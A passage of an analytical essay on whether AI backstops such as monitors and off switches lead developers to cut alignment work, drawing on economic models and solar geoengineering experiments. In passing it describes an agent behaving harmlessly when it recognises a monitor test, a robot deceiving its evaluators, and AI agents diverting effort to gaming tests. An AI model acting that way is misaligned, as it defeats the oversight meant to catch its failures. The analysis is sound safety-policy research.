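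If the lab thinks twice as much safety work has been done as really has, it chooses C = 2S − k. When S is 4 and there is no cap, this raises C from 3 to 7 and lowers survival from 47% to 17%. A mistake about the overall level of safety doesn't change the direction of the effect, but compensation becomes stronger when the lab overestimates how much each further piece of safety work achieves.

In practice the lab also needs time to respond, so risk is lower from the day a safety measure starts working until the lab has built or released something more dangerous. This delay makes the long-run effect hard to see, because a funder who checks a month after paying for a monitor may find the agent still doing the same jobs.

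A commenter on *notes on risk compensation* doubted that the effect mattered for AI, because companies were already moving at nearly full speed and had little restraint to give up. Trammell agreed that this was true at the time, but thought it could change once systems offered huge benefits along with large risks. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so his judgement shouldn't settle the matter now. A regulator can ask a company which systems or uses it is holding back for safety reasons, and whether it would release them if it had the proposed backstop. If it is holding none back, there is little room for risk compensation.

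The commenter also argued that much safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are. Such agreement can reduce the chance that the most optimistic developer goes ahead when everyone else would wait. Testing a monitor could have the same benefit if the company published the failures as well as the successes.

### The dangerous valley

A developer can gain from a decision that makes everyone else worse off. Guest and colleagues call one version of this the dangerous valley problem. A developer won't deploy a very badly aligned system, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. Deploying a very well aligned system is mostly safe. In between, a system may be safe enough for the developer to profit from deploying it but too dangerous for society as a whole. Alignment work that brings a very badly aligned system only this far does harm, because it gives the developer a reason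 to deploy it.

Guest and colleagues give no numbers, but some can be calculated from Trammell's model. Suppose that a unit of capability is worth a tenth as much to the public as to the lab, and that both value life without the AI at 1. When S is 1, the lab deploys nothing and the expected outcome is worth 1 to the public. When S is 4, the lab chooses C = 3 and the expected outcome is worth 0.61 to the public. If C is capped at 3, the public doesn't get back to 1 until S is about 11.4. The valley is the range of S between 1 and 11.4. Raising S from 4 to 8 would make people safer but still leave them worse off than if the lab had never deployed the system.

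*Safeguarding the safeguards* is about alignment work, but its argument applies just as well to backstops. A monitor that catches half of an agent's attempts at fraud might be enough to persuade a bank to use the agent, even though the remaining fraud would cost the bank's customers more than the agent saved them. The bank could make this choice while fully understanding the risk, because its customers bear most of it.

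Guest and colleagues therefore recommend changing who decides whether to deploy a model. Under a licensing system, for example, a regulator could block a deployment that was profitable for the developer but too risky for society. Strong security around a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would also help by stopping a more reckless group from stealing and deploying it. A government that funds a backstop without the power to block deployment may only be helping the developer reach the point where it is willing to deploy.

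### A false sense of security

People can also deploy a dangerous system because they think it is safer than it is. Guest and colleagues describe three ways alignment work can lead to this mistake. One is that a system appears aligned when it is not. For example, a robot meant to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, which made the people judging it think it had succeeded. A backstop could lead to the same mistake if an agent behaved harmlessly whenever it recognised that someone was testing the monitor.

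Methods that work on today's systems may also fail on more capable ones. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which was visibly misaligned at release. Microsoft could apparently have used existing training methods to make it behave better. They argue that releasing it without that training may have been good for the world, because the failure did little harm and made more people aware of the problem. This is a judgement about one case, and it depends on people having learned something from the failure that they wouldn't have learned otherwise.

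Companies may also do safety work mainly to improve their reputations, which Guest and colleagues call safety-washing. A backstop could serve this purpose well, because a company can easily say it has an emergency shutdown system, and outsiders would find the claim hard to check.

To guard against false security, Guest and colleagues want outside auditors to assess high-risk systems, and researchers to state whether a method is likely to keep working as AI becomes more capable. They also want developers to keep the ability to restrict or withdraw a system after deployment, in case they have misjudged it. That ability is itself a backstop, so even people who worry about false security can favor having one. But developers need accurate information about how well it works. In the alignment-effort model, the company with a 50% backstop runs a risk of 5% only because it believes the figure is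 90%. If it knew the true figure, it would do 3.9 units of alignment work and its risk would be 1%.

Guest and colleagues describe two other problems. The relative progress problem is that alignment work can speed up the development of more capable AI, for instance by making current products more profitable, which funds the next generation. A monitor that made agents easier to sell could do the same. The bad principal problem is that alignment helps whoever controls the system, including a government that wants to use it for mass surveillance. A reliable off switch might make such a government more willing to use powerful AI, because it would have less to fear from losing control.

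### When one company builds on another's model

Many companies build products on a model that another company trained. The company that has to install a backstop may therefore not be the one that does most of the alignment work, and each can adjust to what the other does.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a safety requirement for one company can lead another to do less for safety. In the simplest version of their model, a general-purpose developer raises a product's safety from zero to some level, and then a specialist, such as a medical software company, can raise it further. Each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. The two companies share revenue equal to the product's final safety level.

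If they share the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5 and each earns a profit of about 0.19. If a regulator then requires the specialist to deliver a level of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to supply the whole 0.49. The specialist does so because its revenue of 0.245 is slightly more than its cost of 0.240. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls almost to zero, and the product is a little less safe than it was without the rule.

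Before the rule, the developer could also have added nothing, but then the specialist would have stopped at 0.25 and the developer would have lost revenue. The rule protects the developer from that loss. By the same formulas, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety when the companies share revenue equally. A requirement of 0.38, for example, would lower it by almost a quarter.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, for every revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak requirement on the specialist backfires. The range of requirements that backfire is wider when the developer's share is larger. Requirements on both companies can avoid the problem, because the developer can no longer leave all the work to the specialist.

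*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more reassuring conclusion. It considers a provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training.

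Each agency has a level of safety training that it wants to reach and adds whatever the provider has left out. Suppose an agency wants 10 units. If the provider's training is worth 4 units to it, the agency adds 6. If the provider's is worth 7, the agency adds 3. Each unit from the provider replaces one unit from the agency, so the total stays at 10. Once the provider supplies more than 10 units, the agency adds nothing and the total starts to rise. The company in the alignment-effort model responded in the same way to its 90% backstop, cutting alignment work until its risk was back at 1%.

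The provider is likely to invest too little. Its training helps every agency, but it negotiates a fee with each one separately and receives only part of the benefit. The agencies would be willing to pay more as a group, but separate negotiations don't produce that payment. The agencies themselves generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because competition lets an agency with a safer chatbot take customers from its rivals. Adding competitors can still reduce safety investment, since each agency then has less profit to protect.

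### Why the two models disagree

A weak requirement on the agencies doesn't backfire in Tsoy's model. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to how they represent costs and to their model's lack of competition and detailed bargaining.

Much of the difference between the two models comes from how they assume costs rise. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each extra unit of safety costs the specialist more than the last. Without a rule, the specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so it doesn't make up for a developer that does less. In Tsoy's model, each extra unit of training costs the same, and the agencies make up any shortfall until they reach their own target. A legal minimum below that target gives the provider no protection it didn't already have. A minimum above the target raises safety, although a very strict one might lead the agencies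 to stop using the AI.

A regulator who wants hospitals to monitor the AI they buy should therefore ask whether the hospitals would already make up for poor alignment by the developer. If they would, a modest monitoring rule is unlikely to change the developer's behaviour. If they wouldn't, the developer may conclude from the rule that someone else now has to deal with the problem.

Both models treat safety as a single quantity that either company can add to. That is more reasonable for two rounds of safety training than for alignment and a monitor, which catch different failures. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety training makes accidents rarer in a predictable way. An agency can learn from complaints about bad legal advice, but it has no similar record for estimating how likely its chatbot is to help cause a catastrophe.

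### Racing and market discipline

Competition between developers may change how they use the savings from a backstop. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied an early version of this question in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win the race, but it can also make the system harder to keep safe.

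Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power a developer uses for them, and that doubling performance makes safety four times as hard to achieve. If a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster doubles the computing power it uses for both, its chance falls to 86%. Cheaper computing power therefore makes the race more dangerous if safety becomes much harder as performance improves, but safer if safety becomes only slightly harder.

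Jensen and colleagues also found that subsidizing a more careful developer doesn't always reduce the risk of disaster. A very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But a subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely. A philanthropist who pays for such a company's monitoring may also raise the risk if the company spends the savings on getting ahead.

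Market prices can also directly discourage AI systems from neglecting useful work. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divide their computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as getting high scores on tests without solving the intended problem. The agents' objectives include the firm's profit as well as success at the unauthorised task. If they neglect useful work, firms hire fewer people and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to do more of it.

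This discipline can fail when misbehaviour at many firms threatens them all. As agents divert more capacity, a shared disaster becomes more likely. The disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' test scores, so the agents have less reason to do useful work and may divert still more. In Pinter's numerical example, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3% of their capacity or about 87%. Each firm takes the shared risk as given when it invests in AI, so it ignores most of the danger it adds for the others.

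A backstop can improve the agents' behaviour in this model. In Pinter's example, the disaster destroys 99% of output. If a backstop limited the loss to half of output and nothing else changed, the same equations would allow only one outcome, in which the agents divert about 2% of their capacity. They would misbehave less because profits would remain worth pursuing. This result depends on the agents caring about profits and on firms not buying more AI once the disaster is less severe.

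Firms in the model can also pay for verification, which makes diversion less attractive to their agents. If all firms verify more, useful work increases and wages rise. The higher wages make useful AI work less profitable and partly undo the improvement, even if no firm becomes less careful. Pinter finds that moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification can still leave people better off, because it lowers the shared risk without reducing useful production.

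To estimate the size of these effects, Pinter asked leading AI models for realistic values to use in the one-sector version of the model. With their central estimates, the model produced a single outcome with fairly little diversion, and the shared risk added little to it. Less favourable estimates implied much larger losses. These values are the AI models' guesses rather than measurements of how AI agents behave, so they are weak grounds for relying on market discipline.

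## Reading the experiments on solar geoengineering

The models of how a developer would respond to a backstop rely on invented or estimated numbers. Experiments can measure how people respond to a fallback, and researchers have run many of them on solar geoengineering. They usually pick people at random to read about the technology, then compare their support for emissions cuts with that of people who didn't. Because the readers are chosen at random, a difference too large to be luck is probably due to the text.

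Reading about solar geoengineering may make people feel less need to cut emissions, as critics fear. It may instead alarm them into wanting more cuts, as Wagner and Zizzamia suggested, which researchers call the clarion call effect. Some experiments have found the first effect and some the second, but most have found no clear change.

### Surveys that found little change

In April 2024, researchers gave 2,509 US residents a short explanation of how carbon emissions warm the planet and divided them at random into four groups. One group read nothing more, one read that cutting emissions was essential, one read about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and one read both messages. The text on spraying described its risks and benefits and left readers to decide whether it could replace emissions cuts. Everyone then rated eight climate policies, including a carbon tax and stricter fuel-efficiency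 standards.

Most readers took in the new information. About 70% of those who read about spraying later recognised it as something some experts consider promising, compared with about 20% of the others. Yet support for emissions policy hardly changed. It was 0.053 standard deviations higher among people who read both messages than among people who read neither, roughly enough to move someone in the middle of a group of 100 up two places. The p-value was 0.099, meaning that if the messages had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. These figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to +0.12, so any fall in support was probably very small. The comparison includes the message in favour of emissions cuts, but the estimate for the spraying text alone was also slightly positive.

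Reading about spraying did change people's views about technology. They were more likely to think that delaying emissions cuts could lead to the use of unproven and harmful technologies, and less likely to think that technology could solve the problem without large cuts. The text seems to have made climate change look harder to solve, but not to have made people want much more done about it.

People may act differently from how they answer surveys, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, also measured behaviour. They published their analysis plan in advance and had 2,284 US participants after excluding people who failed attention and comprehension checks. To hide the study's purpose, they had everyone read about abortion and the gene-editing method CRISPR, plus a third topic that varied between groups. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering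 questions about the texts, and could keep the money or give it to one of three charities, including one that worked on climate change. They could also click on links to real petitions.

| Outcome | Read about racism | Read about emissions cuts | Read about solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
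| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

None of the differences between the solar geoengineering group and the racism group was statistically significant. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested whether they could rule out effects above a certain size, and concluded that the text changed the share of people giving to the climate charity by less than 5 percentage points. That limit is loose, because only about 15% of people gave, so a fall of 5 points would mean losing a third of the donors. The 95% confidence interval from their regression results is tighter, running from a fall of about 2.7 points to a rise of about 3.9. The text could still have discouraged almost a fifth of the donors from giving, though the best estimate is that it discouraged none.

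One comparison does suggest a loss. People who read about solar geoengineering were less likely to say they would cut their own emissions than people who read about emissions cuts, and this gap was statistically significant. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo hadn't planned this test. They don't count the result as moral hazard, because the solar geoengineering group had much the same intentions as people who had read nothing about the climate. That is reasonable if the question is whether hearing about the technology makes people less willing to cut emissions. But newspapers have limited space for climate stories, and if an article on solar geoengineering replaces one on emissions cuts, the comparison between those two texts is the relevant one. Even then, the evidence for a loss is weak, since there was no such gap in donations or petition clicks.

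The experiment may also have been too weak a test. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo acknowledge that hiding the topic among several others could have reduced its effect. More than half of the participants also said they already knew about interventions of this kind, so many of them may have learned little from the text.

### Advertisements on Facebook

In 2019 Wagner and Merk wrote that the loss of effort was clearly real, but their own experiments gave this claim much less support. For *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (2024), Merk and Wagner showed about 340,000 Facebook users one advertisement each from a large US environmental group in 2018 and 2019. The advertisement was about either ordinary climate action or a form of geoengineering. They then counted how many people liked the group's page or signed up for its newsletter.

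In the first experiment, with about 172,000 users, mentioning solar geoengineering instead of clean technology in an advertisement for "rational" or "sensible" climate policy made no significant difference. Only an inflammatory version, which called solar geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse against climate action", had an effect. Merk and Wagner compared it with an advertisement that attacked the oil industry without mentioning the technology. Among users interested in the environment, mentioning solar geoengineering raised likes from conservatives by 0.61 percentage points and lowered likes from liberals by 0.74 points. Merk and Wagner attribute this mainly to strong reactions to the attack on the oil industry, which pleased liberals and put off conservatives.

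The newsletter experiment is a large exception to the paper's title. Among liberals, 2.06% of those who saw an advertisement about cutting emissions signed up. The rate was 1.25% for an advertisement that presented solar geoengineering as a substitute for emissions cuts, and 0.89%, less than half the first rate, for one that warned readers not to let geoengineering distract them. Merk and Wagner describe these results as crowding out engagement with climate action, although they conclude that overall there was little effect in either direction.

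The fall is hard to interpret. People who signed up through the "substitute" advertisement were agreeing to help the group explore solar geoengineering, so someone who cared a great deal about emissions cuts might have refused for that reason. The advertisement with the warning avoids this problem because people who signed up through it were agreeing to help reduce emissions, as with the ordinary one. But it was longer and more complicated, and people may have scrolled past it. When people could respond to the same messages with a like instead of an email address, liberals did so about as often as they did for the ordinary advertisement, and moderates liked the one with the warning more often than the ordinary one (3.56% against 2.55%). If learning about solar geoengineering had made people care less about emissions, likes should probably have fallen too.

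The sample is more than a hundred times larger than in most surveys on the subject, which makes small differences easier to detect. But a larger sample doesn't show whether a like came from someone who wants emissions cuts or someone who wants to avoid them.

### Optimistic descriptions

The best-known evidence that solar geoengineering weakens support for emissions cuts comes from a US experiment that tested different descriptions of the technology. *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi, Maki and colleagues, 2019) found that some descriptions reduced support for emissions cuts among conservatives and non-conservatives alike. Support fell most clearly after people read a very optimistic text, which suggested that with this technology they wouldn't have to do much more. A more moderate description had no such effect.

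Other researchers disagree about how much this result depends on the optimistic description. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo report that support fell with every description, though the drop varied in size and statistical significance. These accounts are compatible if the moderate text produced a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Either way, the effect was larger when the technology sounded like a solution.

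This result may matter more outside the laboratory than the many null results around it suggest. Most experimenters write balanced texts that list the risks, because they want to know how people respond to accurate information. A company selling solar geoengineering, or a politician looking for a reason to postpone a carbon tax, would not have that aim. Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine, for *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024), that researchers can produce moral hazard or its opposite if they "dial up things to 1,000", but that sensible descriptions produce neither, which is reassuring only to the extent that people hear such descriptions.

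Bolsen, Palm and Luke (2023), in *Public response to solar geoengineering*, found that how a message presented the technology had a strong and lasting effect on people's beliefs about it and support for it. This finding is about support for solar geoengineering itself, though, and people can come to like a fallback without wanting fewer emissions cuts.

### The clarion call

In two experiments, people did more for the climate after learning about solar geoengineering. For *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2015), Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz gave 658 people in Germany €10 each. Participants could keep the money or spend some of it on carbon offsets, which pay for emissions cuts elsewhere. Each offset cost €1 and covered 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

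People who read a basic text on climate change bought 4.00 offsets on average. Those who also read about solar geoengineering bought 4.59, and those who read an equally long extra text about climate change bought 4.22. These differences could be due to chance. After Merk and colleagues adjusted for other differences between participants, such as education and how well they thought offsets worked, the increase from reading about solar geoengineering was 0.77 offsets (p = 0.011).

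Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, asked 1,571 US adults how they would vote on a carbon tax that would cost the average person $10 a month. Support was 65.5% among those who read nothing about solar geoengineering and 68.7% among those who did. The 3.2-point gap had a p-value of 0.172. After adjustment, the gap was 3.5 points, with a p-value of 0.040.

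In both experiments, the overall increase was statistically significant only after adjustment. But the researchers measured some of the variables they adjusted for after participants had read the text, which is a problem because the text could have changed participants' answers. Merk and colleagues adjusted for how effective people thought offsets were and how strongly they felt a moral duty to help. Cherry and colleagues adjusted for how well people thought the tax would work and whether they thought it would hurt the local economy.

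Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 50 believe in offsets and buy six each, while the other 50 doubt them and buy two each, for an average of 4.0. Reading a text on solar geoengineering then turns ten believers into doubters, and the average falls to 3.6. An analyst who adjusts for belief in offsets will compare believers with believers and doubters with doubters, find no difference within either group, and conclude that the text had no effect. The adjustment has removed the change that the experiment was meant to detect. With other numbers, the same mistake could make a fall look like a rise.

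This doesn't prove that either result is wrong. In the carbon tax survey, the adjustment barely changed the size of the gap and mostly made the estimate more precise. But the safer unadjusted comparison is consistent with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 8. The German experiment has a further problem. Merk and colleagues excluded almost half of the 1,262 people who finished, most of them because they had answered too quickly to have read the material, but 210 because they had answered "don't know" to a question the analysis needed. If the text on solar geoengineering affected who gave that answer, the remaining groups were no longer properly random.

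It is also unclear who responds to the clarion call. Cherry and colleagues found an increase of about 6 points among people with egalitarian or communitarian views and almost none among people with hierarchical or individualistic ones. The 2024 US survey found, if anything, the reverse. After reading about spraying, liberals became slightly less supportive of emissions policy and everyone else became slightly more supportive, though the difference could have been due to chance.

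The increase, if it is real, could come from alarm about climate change or from dislike of the technology. In the German experiment, 42% of those who read about solar geoengineering said it had made them more alarmed about climate change, and only 3% said it had made them less alarmed. But people whose alarm hadn't changed also bought more offsets, so Merk and colleagues think people were mainly trying to prevent a future in which someone would use the technology. If so, a fallback that people found reassuring would probably have no such benefit. However, the small number of participants who thought solar geoengineering would work didn't buy fewer offsets than the comparison groups.

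Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo argue that better-designed studies are more likely to find no moral hazard. They compared five earlier papers on whether they hid their purpose, allowed for the effect of simply thinking about climate change, and measured behaviour. By their count, the two strongest papers met two of these standards and found no moral hazard, while the other three met fewer and found effects in one direction or the other. Five papers are too few to establish a pattern, and the scoring seems harsh on Merk and colleagues, whose comparison groups also read about climate change and whose participants spent real money.

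### Games in which players react to one another

Unlike someone filling in a survey alone, countries need to consider what others will do, because each benefits from the others' emissions cuts and would prefer to leave the cost to them. They might also worry that another country will use solar geoengineering without asking. Economists study these reactions with games in which players can lose real money.

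In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (2022), Cherry, Kroll and colleagues had 120 students play a game in groups of three. In each of 15 rounds, every player received 100 units of play money and chose how much to invest in protecting the whole group from a coming loss. From the sixth round, some players also had a fallback. After seeing how much their group had invested, each of them could choose a level of solar geoengineering at no cost, and the highest level anyone chose applied to the whole group. Geoengineering reduced the loss but couldn't eliminate it. Too much was as unwelcome as too little, and players differed in how much they wanted.

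During the first five rounds, when nobody had the fallback, players in both sets of groups invested about 48 units. Over the next ten rounds, players without the fallback invested an average of 32.6, and players with it invested 41.0 (p = 0.029). Investment usually declines in games like this as people tire of paying for others. The fallback seems to have slowed that decline rather than raised investment above its starting level. Part of the gap could also be due to the rule change itself, since players often cooperate more when a game changes or restarts, and only the groups with the fallback received new rules.

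Cherry and colleagues suggest that players were afraid of each other. On average, groups ended up with 25% more solar geoengineering than was best for them, usually because of the player who wanted the most. Investing more in the first stage reduced the need for the fallback, and so limited the damage this player could do. The explanation makes sense for a technology that one country could impose on the rest of the world, but it wouldn't apply to a fallback that can only help.

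A later game varied how likely the fallback was to work. In *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (2023), Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy had 104 people play in groups of four, with 200 tokens per group. Each token contributed protected 1% of everyone's remaining tokens, so 100 tokens protected them completely. If a group with the fallback contributed fewer than 100, any member could use the fallback. It would then either save or destroy all the remaining tokens, and players knew the odds before they contributed.

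| Chance that the fallback works | Average group contribution | Groups that reached 100 tokens | Players who used the fallback when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 77.9 | 7.7% | – |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8.3% | 79.5% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36.1% | 15.3% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33.3% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 95.0 | 38.9% | 6.8% |

Contributions rose in three of the four cases, and Cherry and colleagues conclude that the threat of solar geoengineering tends to increase cooperation. But in those three cases the technology was hardly a fallback. A group that contributed 78 tokens would keep 78% of what it had left if nobody used the technology, but only 50% on average if somebody used a version with an even chance of success. Players had good reason to fear that somebody would use it anyway. About 15% of players did when the odds were even, so if players decided independently, at least one member of a group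 of four would use it almost half the time.

The 90% version was the only one worth using and the only one that lowered contributions, by about 16%. That fall wasn't statistically significant, but with just 36 group results, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. A simple model of self-interested players predicted that contributions would fall to zero in this case, but they stayed at 65 tokens.

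### Expecting other people to relax

Worrying about moral hazard can itself change what people do. Andrews, Delton and Kline tested this in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), using groups of one "policymaker" and four "citizens". Their book, *Climate Games* (2024), describes the game in detail. Each citizen had 100 tokens, worth a cent each, and the policymaker had 60. A disaster would wipe out everything unless the citizens contributed 160 tokens in total.

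The policymaker could also use solar geoengineering, which cost nothing and couldn't make matters worse. It had a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of preventing the disaster by itself. The policymaker knew the exact chance, but the citizens knew only the five possibilities and whether the policymaker had used the technology.

Citizens contributed about the same amount whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering. In a second experiment, Andrews and colleagues withheld the possible odds from some citizens, to see whether not knowing would make them too optimistic, and added groups that never heard about geoengineering. Citizens contributed about 50 tokens each in every version, more than the 40 each their group needed. Those who had heard about geoengineering contributed very slightly less than those who hadn't.

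Almost all the policymakers (99%) used the technology when it had a 90% chance of working, but only 39% did when the chance was 10%. Andrews and colleagues think those who held back were afraid the citizens would relax and leave the group relying on something that would probably fail. If so, fear of moral hazard led them to withhold free, harmless protection from citizens who weren't going to relax. But some policymakers may just have thought a 10% chance wasn't worth bothering with, and their choices alone don't show which motive they had.

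The result for citizens is also narrower than it looks. Andrews and colleagues designed the game so that contributing was the best choice even after the policymaker used geoengineering. A citizen who contributed a fair share of 40 tokens would keep 60, while one who contributed nothing and relied on a technology with an average success rate of 50% would expect to keep about 50. Cutting contributions would therefore have been a mistake, and few people made it. The experiment didn't test what people do when a fallback is good enough to make less effort the sensible choice, which is the case that economic models of moral hazard describe.

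### How far the null results go

Keith asked in 2000 whether "mere knowledge" of a cheap fallback would weaken the will to cut emissions. The experiments are fairly good evidence that, among members of the public who read a balanced description, it mostly doesn't, or that the effect is too small to detect. That is a strong reason not to omit solar geoengineering from public reports for fear of how ordinary readers would respond.

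However, reading about a technology is very different from living with it. Participants typically read a text for a few minutes, then immediately answered questions or made a small donation. A working programme would be in the news for years, and it would also lower temperatures, so people would have fewer heatwaves to remind them of climate change. Even if one article doesn't change people's opinions, those conditions could slowly change them, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

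Most participants also had little influence over emissions. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo accept that their results are less relevant to anyone concerned mainly with decision-makers, though they point out that politicians pay some attention to what the public wants. Experts may also respond differently. Merk and Wagner cite a 2019 survey in which members of the public showed moral hazard and experts on climate engineering didn't. That result is encouraging about experts, but it also means we can't assume that findings from one group apply to another.

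An average over people can also hide the response that matters most. Suppose a thousand voters read about solar geoengineering and none of them changes their mind, but the head of a power company reads the same article and keeps a coal plant open for ten more years. A survey of all 1,001 would show almost no effect, even though emissions would rise.

Wagner has made this point about the limits of his own research. He and Merk expected vested interests to use solar geoengineering as another excuse to do too little about emissions, and after the Facebook experiments he told Anthropocene Magazine that public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want". A fossil fuel company could save billions by delaying emissions cuts, while participants earned only about $20 on average even in the games with the largest payments. Nobody in any of these experiments faced a decision like an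 AI company's choice of how much to spend on alignment.

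## Measuring the effect for AI

In most of the geoengineering experiments, a balanced description of a fallback barely changed what members of the public wanted done about emissions. That result applies to AI only to the extent that the two cases are similar.

### How AI differs from climate change

Voters have a large say in how far a country cuts its emissions, because elected governments set carbon taxes and fuel standards. AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much alignment work to do. This probably makes a cut in effort more likely in AI than in climate policy. A voter who becomes less concerned about emissions saves almost nothing, since one vote rarely changes a policy. An executive can gain ten product developers by moving ten researchers off alignment, and may only have to persuade a few colleagues.

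Companies with backstops still have a reason to work on alignment, because it makes their products more useful. A country that cuts its emissions pays for the cuts itself but shares the benefit with the whole world, whereas a company whose coding agent stops trying to delete customers' files has a better product to sell. Even if a monitor blocked every deletion, the customer would be left with an unfinished job, so the company would still want to fix the agent. But, as with the house-cleaning robots, this incentive protects only the alignment work that customers notice.

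People also find some fallbacks more frightening than others. In the German experiment, participants seemed to buy more carbon offsets partly to prevent the future use of solar geoengineering. An off switch is unlikely to prompt extra alignment work in the same way, because people like the idea of having one. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 86% of likely US voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. AI backstops are therefore more likely to reduce effort than the fallback in the climate case, except perhaps for drastic ones such as disconnecting a data centre that hospitals rely on.

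Another difference is that monitoring and alignment compete for the same people and computers. A government that paid for research on spraying particles wouldn't have to take engineers away from wind farms, but an AI company that wants a good monitor may well put some of its best alignment researchers on it. That would reduce alignment work even if nobody at the company felt safer, and an experiment that measures only attitudes wouldn't detect the reduction.

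AI companies can also react faster than owners of coal plants, which run for decades, because they can change their research budgets every year. This makes cuts to alignment work easier to start and reverse, so the faster reaction affects the timing of the loss more than its size. It also makes the effect easier to study, because any change should show up within a year or two.

Most of these differences suggest that a backstop would displace more effort in AI than in climate policy. For work on everyday failures, the commercial value of alignment could still outweigh the other differences. It does much less to protect work on rare or future failures, so the reassuring results on geoengineering are weak evidence about the alignment work that people worry about most.

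### Safeguards that people may take for granted

One randomised experiment has tested how people react to news of an AI safeguard, though in an unusual setting. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked respondents to imagine working at a tech company in 2034 and coming to believe that its largest AI model might have subjective experience, the ability to perceive and feel things.

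Some participants read nothing more. Others also read that the company had no safeguards or norms to make painful experiences less likely for the AI, and others read that it did. Everyone then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The table gives the average rating, followed by the share who supported the project somewhat or strongly.

| What participants read about safeguards | AI researchers | US public |
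|---|---|---|
| The company has none | −0.60 (22%) | −0.70 (21%) |
| Nothing | 0.52 (54%) | 0.04 (42%) |
| The company has them | 0.54 (56%) | 0.25 (48%) |

Learning that there were no safeguards greatly reduced support, but learning that there were some made little difference compared with hearing nothing. Perhaps people assume that a company has safeguards unless they hear otherwise. Both texts may also have made people think about AI suffering for the first time, with the reassurance in the safeguards version cancelling out the alarm. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

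If people take safeguards for granted, an experiment that compares participants told about a backstop with participants told nothing will underestimate how much the backstop matters, because those told nothing will already be answering as though it existed.

The finding of no difference is also less certain than it looks. Among the AI researchers, the gap between those who heard about safeguards and those who heard nothing was 0.02 points, but the published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.23 to 0.27. For the public, the gap was 0.21 points, with an interval from about −0.03 to 0.45. Reassurance could therefore have had no effect on the public's support or raised it by almost half a point.

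The evidence is indirect. The safeguards were meant to prevent the AI from suffering, whereas a backstop limits the harm an AI does to people after something has gone wrong. Dreksler and colleagues also measured support for the project as a whole, which is closer to risk compensation than to a loss of alignment work. The result is still useful for studying risk compensation, because it shows that many people's willingness to go ahead depends on whether they think safeguards exist. Among the researchers, support was more than twice as high with safeguards as without them.

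### Experts who trust the off switch

If backstops make people relax, those who trust the off switch most should worry least about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found this pattern among 111 AI experts, most of them academics. About 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and those who agreed tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. Experts who wanted to see AI that outperforms the best human scientists built soon gave the statement an average rating of 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build it.

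We would expect this if trust in the off switch made people less cautious. But an expert who thinks of AI as ordinary software would probably also believe that it is easy to switch off, that the risks are exaggerated and that faster progress is good, even if none of these beliefs caused the others.

Experts who knew less about safety research also tended to trust the off switch more. Field asked how well they knew scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew the concept fairly well or very well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. If learning about oversight makes people more realistic about backstops, companies could reduce misplaced trust in them by training their managers.

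The numbers are too small to show this. Only 23% of the sample, about 25 people, knew the concept that well, so the 15% is about four people. Some of those 25 were probably professional safety researchers, who gave the off-switch statement an average rating of just 1.29. People who already doubt that AI will be easy to control may be more likely to go into safety research. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, so the respondents may not be typical of AI experts.

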